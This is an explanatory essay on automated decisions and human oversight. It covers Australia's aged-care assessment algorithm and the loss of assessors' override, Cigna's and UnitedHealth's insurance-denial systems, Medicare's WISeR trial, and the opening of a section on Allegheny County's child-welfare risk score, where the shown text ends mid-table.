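HMRC's temporary staff had no employment records in front of them to show that a parent was still working in Britain. Australia's aged-care assessors know much more about the people they assess, and may spend up to three hours on someone with complex needs. But since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, software has decided how much home care the government will fund for each person, and assessors are not allowed to replace a result they think is wrong.

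The software is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing developed after a royal commission on aged care called in 2021 for a single assessment process. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

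### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or phones the older person and records answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, which include scales for mobility, memory, depression and incontinence.

The classification algorithm processes this information in three steps, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The first step covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules, which supplement the Act, spell out the first two steps. They don't contain the regression equations used in the third, which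 are formulas whose weights come from a statistical analysis of earlier assessments.

The algorithm can classify someone as ineligible for ongoing help, place them in a basic home-support programme, or assign them one of eight levels of Support at Home, the programme for people who need more. A critical commentary, Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, puts the lowest level at A$10,731 a year and the highest at A$78,106. Moving one level up or down changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

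Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but neither the funding level nor the priority depends on them. Julia Atkinson, who oversees home-support operations at the department, told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that using the notes in the algorithm was "not practical", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* She said the notes still mattered because they helped the assessor write a support plan afterwards.

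Suppose Joan, who is 83, walks well and can wash and dress herself, but neighbours have twice found her wandering outside at night. None of the available answers to the set questions covers this, so her assessor describes it in a note. The algorithm assigns Joan level 4, although the assessor thinks she needs level 5. The assessor can record the wandering in the support plan and suggest services to deal with it, but Joan will have only level 4 funding to pay for them.

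### How assessors lost the override

Work on the IAT began with prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people, and in 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month national trial. Atkinson told the senators that assessors could override the tool during the trial period.

The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to judge whether the 2023 data were good enough to build a classification system. In its review, which is among the documents from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. It said its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. The scope of the review did not include whether the system would perform well enough to make that decision without a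 person.

Taylor Fry found gaps in the data too. Fewer than 3% of the assessments (at most about 660) included the scales for incontinence or for depression in older people, probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance. An algorithm built on these data would have had less information about problems like Joan's than about difficulty walking or dressing.

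The department says it later used a much larger set of data, more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, to adjust the algorithm before the results became binding. The inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, those assessments could not have informed the decision. Greg Pugh, the senior official in charge of home support, told senators only that the decision was "made by government".

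Assessors seem to have learned of the change much later. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override*, early guidance had promised them an override. Just before the new Act took effect, the department issued a revised assessment manual. It let assessors depart from the software's result only to recommend a place in residential care or short-term services such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from one ongoing home-support level to another. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said this was based on "clear legal guidance", because section 81-10 of the Rules set the criteria for each level and didn't allow a different level.

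The legal position had apparently been less clear to the department's staff earlier that month, when they were still exchanging example scenarios for the guidance. On 19 October an official wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out much of this exchange, partly citing legal privilege, so it isn't clear how staff resolved the question.

The software kept an override function for the permitted cases and prompted assessors for a reason each time they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any breaches of the guidance with the assessment organisations through contract management, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. If Joan's assessor had used the function to give Joan level 5, she would, on the department's reading, have exceeded her legal power, and the department could have raised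 the breach with her employer.

### What the human decides

An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services, still has to decide Joan's level. Senator David Pocock asked officials what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Atkinson called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool as they were trained to. She then said, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". In making that decision, the assessor also confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

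That check can catch some errors. If someone had wrongly recorded that Joan couldn't walk, a careful delegate might notice, and the department lets delegates ask for a correction within 42 days. But the delegate checks the data coding, not whether the algorithm produced the right result from it. She may have the information, competence and time that meaningful human involvement requires, but she lacks the authority to change the result. Nurses in Arkansas faced the same restriction under the state's formula for home-care hours.

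Assessors and delegates who disagreed with a result initially had no formal way to challenge it themselves. The department's prepared answer for such cases was that the older person, or a registered supporter, had 28 days to ask it to reconsider. The older person or supporter would therefore have to challenge a decision that the assessor already thought was wrong.

Pugh told the inquiry that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it". This is true, but a faulty formula can produce a wrong level even from accurate answers. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed inappropriate results to assessors, and that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that it had "missed the point". If the department blames assessors for every wrong result, they have to answer for weights they have never seen,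 instead of the people who chose those weights.

Assessors who cannot change the result might be tempted to change the answers instead, as some caseworkers in Poland did to get jobseekers into the group they wanted. Nothing published so far shows that Australian assessors do this, but they have an incentive to. It would be hard to detect because an exaggerated answer about a person's ability to dress would look like any other answer, whereas an override leaves a reason on file that a supervisor can question. If the department used the assessment to update the algorithm, the false answer would also affect other people's results.

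By barring assessors from changing the result, the department also gave up a good way of finding faults in the algorithm. If assessors had overridden the level it assigned to a large share of people with dementia, their recorded reasons would have shown where to look. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, officials couldn't tell them.

### How many decisions change on review

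The number of people asking for a review rose sharply. Pugh gave the inquiry the first set of figures in the table, and Liao reports the second.

| | At the Senate hearing | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of those finalised | 13% | 22% |

In the whole of 2024–25, under the old assessment system, there were 170 requests.

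The 22% understates how often people succeeded when a reviewer reached a decision. Of the 606 requests, older people withdrew 215, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases. Liao's breakdown leaves out 65 requests. Reviewers changed 46% of the decisions they ruled on if they upheld the original decision in all 65 of those cases, and 59% if they upheld it in none.

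Neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and less likely to give up. If assessments continued at the previous year's pace, fewer than 1% of the people assessed since November had asked for a review. Many of the rest may have been content with the result, but others may not have known they could challenge it, or may have been too ill to try. The Hindustan Times commentary points out that people often don't know which answers led to their level, which makes it hard to explain what is wrong with it.

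The figures also don't show why reviewers changed 132 decisions. The reviewers may have corrected answers and rerun the algorithm. A reviewer applying the same Rules presumably has no more freedom than the delegate to choose another level, so Joan's request might fail if every recorded answer was accurate.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, which is fatal and can progress very quickly, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints might miss the faults in the algorithm.

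Anderson published his 104-page report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his main conclusion, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* nevertheless reports that he found many of the outcomes inappropriate. This seems to be based on the complaints he received. One came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait despite substantial needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

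Anderson's harshest finding was that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of the law it had drawn up, and had not known what kind of framework it was supposed to produce. This is consistent with staff still working on the guidance in October 2025, less than two weeks before the Act took effect. The finding also weakens the department's claim that assessors were merely receiving a clarification.

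Anderson also criticised the department's supervision of the contracted organisations. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report, says the department had not made sure that these organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. These failings are especially damaging because the department blames bad results on bad answers. Assessors carry out about 24% of assessments by phone, when they can't watch someone get out of a chair, so the department had good reason to check their work closely. Anderson also found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

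The department had defended the tool by citing its trials and consultations. Anderson replied that these concerned earlier versions of the IAT and earlier legislation, and that the department had held no meaningful consultation on the current model. The 2023 trial had tested questions and collected data, so it could not show how well the later algorithm would work once its results were binding.

Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box". An official had written in October 2025 that the algorithm was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because regression equations are simple enough for a statistician to check, but only if the department publishes them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after launch and less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed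 this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. If they could, Joan's family could give her answers to a statistician and find out whether the software had applied its rules correctly.

Anderson found that the department had failed to comply with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions. The department could have met recommendation 17.1, on review and transparency, by itself, and the official's email shows that staff were discussing it before the IAT launched. The department deserves less blame over recommendation 17.2, because a single department could not have set up an auditor for the whole government. But it could have paid for an independent audit of its own algorithm.

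Critics had already compared the IAT to Robodebt. In February 2026, Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in parliament whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged-care advisory panel, made the same comparison. The comparison fits the IAT's secrecy and weak human checks better than its calculation. Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, and a single example could show that it was wrong, whereas the law makes the IAT's result binding, and nobody outside the department has yet shown how often it is wrong.

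### The case for a binding result

Pugh told senators that "the old system wasn't working". People with similar needs received very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25% of home-care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Some places have older or sicker populations than others, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. Removing the assessor's discretion over the level is a direct response to this unfairness.

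Pugh also argued that some people had received more than they needed, since A$4 billion in the old packages had gone unspent. This evidence is weaker, because people can also leave money unspent when no local provider has staff available. Rae later similarly blamed providers' limited capacity for a A$1.4 billion underspend on home care.

The department also says that funding is limited and that standard assessments allocate it more fairly. An assessor sees Joan but not the people who will wait longer if Joan gets more. By 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level. If assessors could raise levels freely, many would probably do so out of sympathy, and the old differences between regions might return. The same problem arises with priority, because moving Joan up the queue does not create another package, so somebody else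 has to wait.

But a binding algorithm shares out a limited budget fairly only if it measures need well. According to the Hindustan Times commentary, the best test would be to find out what care assessed people later needed and whether the services they received led to good outcomes. The commentary found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need. An algorithm built this way could still be more consistent than individual assessors, since it would combine many experts' opinions. It would be less reliable for someone with an unusual combination of problems that the experts had seldom considered.

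The commentary adds that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound. But an overestimate on one scale can offset an underestimate on another, and most people don't take every test. Still, for someone near the boundary between two levels, one mistake can make a difference of thousands of dollars a year. The commentary also suggests that the algorithm may give people less than experts would, particularly for cognitive and safety needs, but gives no figures. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the department had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

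As in Arkansas, the department could have limited overrides without banning them. Its software already prompted assessors for their reasons, and the department planned to monitor how often they used overrides. It could also have required a second clinician to approve each change and published the override rate for every region.

Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute another decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second condition may be too broad. More funding is in almost anyone's best interests, so on a loose reading it could justify raising nearly every level. "Clinically inappropriate" is a better test, because the delegate has to say which need the algorithm missed. EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" the recommendation.

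### Exceptions and proposed changes

The government has so far preferred to make exceptions. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the IAT had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The pathway helps people who have a well-known illness and an organised charity to represent them, but someone with a rarer disease that progresses just as fast still depends on the algorithm.

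In July the government announced a process for assessors to refer complex cases to the department if the funding didn't match the person's needs. This gave Joan's assessor a way to object, but she still couldn't set the funding level herself. Liao reports that the algorithm still determined the final funding level. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal. Anderson doubted the plan would be enough.

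On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a new way to have some decisions reviewed more thoroughly. This is presumably the review route for exceptional circumstances that the government expects to open in January 2027. How useful it is will depend on what counts as exceptional and whether the reviewer can choose another level or only correct the answers.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, has introduced a bill that goes further. It would let qualified assessors change a result they thought was wrong in their clinical judgment, and require decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had made a mistake could ask for a new assessment. This would cover people who had missed the 28-day deadline, but it could also add to the queue for assessments.

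In November 2026, a Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the interim report made 19 recommendations and urged the government to change the law immediately so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment. With that power, Joan's assessor could correct the level before the decision took effect, without first having to persuade someone at the department.

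The senators argued that both algorithms often underestimated people's needs. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a short blog summary from Yesil Science, adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. A wrong priority category can delay one person's care, but correcting it won't shorten the overall queue. Shortening the queue would take more funded packages and enough workers to provide the care. Rae defended the government's record by saying it had doubled the aged-care budget to A$44 billion since 2022.

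The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could ask experienced clinicians to assess a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, a test the Ombudsman did not do. If the clinicians usually chose the same level as the algorithm, a narrow power to override would probably be enough. If they consistently chose higher levels for people with dementia, the department would need to correct the formula as well, because otherwise assessors would have to fix the same error repeatedly.

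## American health insurance: coverage denials signed by doctors

Doctors who review claims for American health insurers have the training and authority to approve a claim that software has marked for refusal, but some have signed refusals without opening the patient's file. Australian aged-care assessors are in nearly the opposite position, since they may know exactly why a result is wrong and still be unable to change it.

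These insurers are private companies, and many of their customers are employers. They also run Medicare Advantage, the privately managed version of Medicare, which is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. By 2023, more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, had joined Medicare Advantage, so an insurer's refusal to pay is often a decision about a public benefit.

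### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

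In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system behind that letter. Cigna called it PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna staff had listed tests and treatments and the conditions for which each was acceptable. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against the list. If the pair didn't match the list, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who signed refusals in bulk. A doctor who used to work for Cigna told the reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

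A mismatch may mean that the test was pointless, that the doctor's office chose an imprecise diagnosis code, or that the list leaves out a good reason for the test. The patient's file could often show which explanation was right, but the medical directors didn't see it.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, explained that putting a refusal through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying many cheap claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so refusing the test was worthwhile only if the doctor spent almost no time on each claim.

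Muney said PxDx only picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, some of them for care that could harm the patient. If the list were accurate, a doctor would add little in most cases. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

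### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

ProPublica's figures came from internal Cigna documents, including a spreadsheet that listed the medical directors and the number of PxDx cases each had handled. Over two months in 2022, the medical directors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, refused 121,000 in two months. At the average speed, that would have taken her about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have required about 75 doctors working on nothing else.

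Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet counted refusals. The article doesn't explain how Cigna timed the work. Because the doctors signed in batches, the 1.2-second average doesn't mean that anyone looked at a particular claim for that long. The number of claims PxDx approved is unclear, so the figures don't give a refusal rate. They also can't show how many refusals were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. That is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for the care.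 Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that the system was built to approve claims, because Cigna had already been paying them.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden did. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had found the deficiency through the test itself. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer outside Cigna ruled that it was justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited the records, so the mistake on appeal wasn't caused by a failure to open the file.

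Patients are suing Cigna over the system in a federal court in California. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### How nH Predict estimated a patient's stay

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must agree to pay before treatment begins. They may also stop paying partway through. Both decisions matter to older people leaving hospital after a fall or stroke, who may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility.

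nH Predict estimates how long such a patient will need to stay. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter post critical of the industry, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and produces an expected number of days.

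Senate investigators obtained one such prediction, for a patient who entered a facility in June 2019. The prediction was 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. The timing of the refusal closely matched the prediction, but one case isn't enough to show that the prediction caused it.

A forecast like this can help a family plan, but it is a poor reason to stop paying, because even if it is right on average, some patients will recover more slowly than others who looked similar on admission. To find out whether this patient was one of the slower ones, someone would have to check whether she could walk, wash and take her medicines on day 17.

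The most serious allegation is that managers discouraged staff from making that judgment. HEALTH CARE un-covered says internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 17-day stay could differ from the prediction by only about four hours. If it applied to the average, a coordinator with 20 such patients would have had just over three spare days to share among them, so giving one patient an extra two weeks would have meant sending others home earlier than predicted.

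UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The two accounts are partly compatible, because a coordinator could follow those criteria and still feel pressure from a target.

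### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's data showed a sharp rise in refusals of post-acute care, which people receive in a facility after leaving hospital, while its overall refusal rate barely changed.

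| Prior authorization requests to UnitedHealthcare | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare. But these figures concern admission to a facility, while nH Predict is best known for estimating the length of a stay. Notes to a company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that nH Predict decided admissions.

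naviHealth's highest refusal rates are another reason not to attribute every refusal to nH Predict. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that the company refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. It doesn't use nH Predict for either service, according to a sworn company statement that a federal court accepted.

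The investigators found more direct evidence about a different program. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that tests of an automatic authorization model had produced faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals resulted from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, since people overlook things in long files, but to be sure, the committee would have needed doctors to recheck those refusals independently. The minutes don't show that the model took over refusals from clinicians. The investigators relied on press reports, not company records, for the claim that UnitedHealthcare expected reviewers to follow algorithms' recommendations.

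According to its documents, CVS calculated in 2019 that refusing prior authorization for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the year before. It tested a model built to maximise approvals and concluded that the model approved too many cases. In 2022 it put aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS said its software could not issue a final refusal. The doctors and nurses who issued final refusals could see the software's recommendation, although CVS said it did not direct them to read it.

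Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so they keep what they don't spend on care. According to the investigators, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Some studies the report cites found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care and did as well or better. An insurer can therefore have good reasons for sending a patient home instead of to a nursing facility, but it profits from doing so even without them.

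### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the law firm AGG. If both figures are right, patients appeal about two of every 1,000 refusals and win nearly all of those appeals. These figures don't show whether the other 998 refusals were right.

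Better data come from a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers reviewed had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). They refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Where naviHealth had made the refusal, the insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals.

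Out of every 100 refusals, about 17 were reversed, one was upheld, and 82 went unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of refusals were wrong, or between 2% and 12% of all requests.

As in Michigan and in Australian aged care, the people who appealed may not have been typical. Some denials may have been reversed because the patient's doctor sent missing records with the appeal, not because the first reviewer misjudged the evidence. An insurer that grants nearly every appeal may have decided that contested denials aren't worth defending.

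Estimating the error rate requires examining refusals whether or not the patient appealed. The inspector general did this in 2022 with a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved. That result covers many insurers and services, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict, but it shows that the reversal rate on appeal can be far from the error rate among all refusals.

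An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without making fewer mistakes. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. One described the aim as making the correct decision earlier. The Senate investigators suspected that the company was looking for patients who would appeal rather than for wrongful refusals. If it approved only the cases it expected to lose on appeal, its reversal rate would fall, but patients who never appealed would be no better off.

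### The case against UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, filed in November 2023, is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

No court has decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, which depend on what UnitedHealthcare told its members. UnitedHealthcare wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs say the company used artificial intelligence instead.

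In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the 1% target. It may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs may learn how managers used the predictions without being able to rerun them and test their accuracy.

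The plaintiffs want compensation partly for overpaid premiums, arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid for a review process they didn't get. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if a doctor who read the file would have refused the same claim. UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that UnitedHealth had waited too long.

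UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations except where it states otherwise. Magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of other members. Under this schedule, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

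### WISeR and payment from savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval in advance. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the program carried out about one such review for every hundred people in 2023, compared with nearly two per person in Medicare Advantage. That began to change on 1 January 2026, when the government started a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states.

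*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, opposes a trial in which an AI program screens certain services ordered by doctors, either before treatment or before payment. The contractors that run the program receive a share of the savings from refusals. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced the trial in 2025. Its examples of the services to be screened included skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. CMS said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request.

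There is a reasonable case for checking such services, since Medicare shouldn't pay for operations that don't help, and a refusal before treatment at least spares the patient a surprise bill. But paying contractors a share of the savings gives them a reason to refuse. Suppose a contractor receives 10% of the savings and its software marks an $8,000 procedure for refusal. If its clinician agrees, the contractor earns $800. If she spends half an hour finding a good reason to approve the procedure, the contractor earns nothing and has to pay for her time.

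Requiring her signature doesn't remove this conflict, because she works for the company that gains from a refusal. Taking the $800 back after a successful appeal would help, but the contractor would still profit from wrong refusals that nobody challenged. CMS could address those by having independent doctors check a sample of all refusals and cutting the contractor's pay for the mistakes they find. CMS would also need to look at what happened to the patients, because refusing a necessary operation can save as much as refusing a useless one.

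### Who answers for a wrong denial

A doctor's signature on a refusal proves that she authorised it, or at least that someone used her electronic signature, but not that she read anything. Cigna's medical directors had the competence and authority that meaningful human involvement requires, but according to the former employees, they had neither the patient's records nor the time to read them, so their sign-off was nominal.

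A doctor's signature can even make a mistake harder to correct. Van Terheyden's letter said a doctor had found his test unnecessary, which left him to argue that it was medically necessary. If the letter had said that his diagnosis was not on Cigna's list for that test, his own doctor could have checked the code or explained why the list was too narrow.

A doctor who signs without reading deserves some of the blame, since she could refuse. But Dopke didn't write the list, and she could not have cleared 60,000 claims a month if she had read each file. Patients are suing Cigna, which chose the list and the method of review and expected few people to appeal.

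Medicare Advantage insurers have less excuse for blaming a contractor. UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, and both are defendants in the Lokken case. Other insurers also hire naviHealth, and the inspector general questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. An insurer that reverses 97% of a contractor's appealed denials has good reason to review the denials that patients did not appeal.

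CMS pays the insurers and sets the coverage rules, so it is accountable for how well it checks the insurers. According to the health research organisation KFF, CMS doesn't yet require them to report refusals by type of service. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing could therefore rise ninefold while its published overall rate hardly changed. The inspector general recommended that CMS collect these data and find out why so many initial decisions were being overturned on appeal. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendations about skilled nursing.

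Two senators have since questioned the insurers directly. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reproduces a letter in which they ask Humana whether it still bars AI from making final refusals, and what it has done since October 2025 to stop predictive software from unduly influencing its clinicians. They also ask how many of its reviewers are doctors and how many requests the reviewers handle, which would let them estimate how much time a doctor has for each refusal. They set a deadline of 28 July 2026.

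## Child-protection scores and experiments: when reviewers catch errors

Cigna's doctors could override the software but did not see the patients' files. Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see both a computer-generated risk score and the family's records. For a time after the county introduced the score, a fault made some of the scores wrong. This let researchers study how trained staff decided real cases when shown wrong scores, which would have been unethical to set up deliberately. The staff avoided many of the mistakes, though they did better when a score was too low than when it was too high.

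### How Allegheny scores a call

When someone reports child abuse or neglect, a call worker has to decide whether the county should investigate. Suppose a teacher calls about Marcus, who is six and keeps coming to school hungry. The call alone doesn't show how much danger he is in. The county also holds hundreds of data items about his family, covering earlier allegations, benefits, criminal cases and mental-health care, but these are hard to weigh consistently across calls. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, reduces these data to a score from 1 to 20.

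*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the score is calculated. Developers trained two statistical models on referrals the county received between April 2010 and July 2014. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed outside the home after an investigation, and the other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. Software ranks these probabilities and converts them to scores, with each point covering about a twentieth of cases. The worker sees only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. If Marcus scores 6 and 9 and his baby sister scores 11 and 14, the worker sees 14.

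The models use administrative records, not the teacher's account, so the worker has to combine the two. When a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

### What workers did with wrong scores

The errors came from the database queries that fed the models. Some queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". If Marcus's mother had been reported four times before, for example, the models might have received a count of zero. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far too low or too high.

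De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a choice.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, both before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
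| Met the test for the "mandatory" label, before the tool arrived | 58% |
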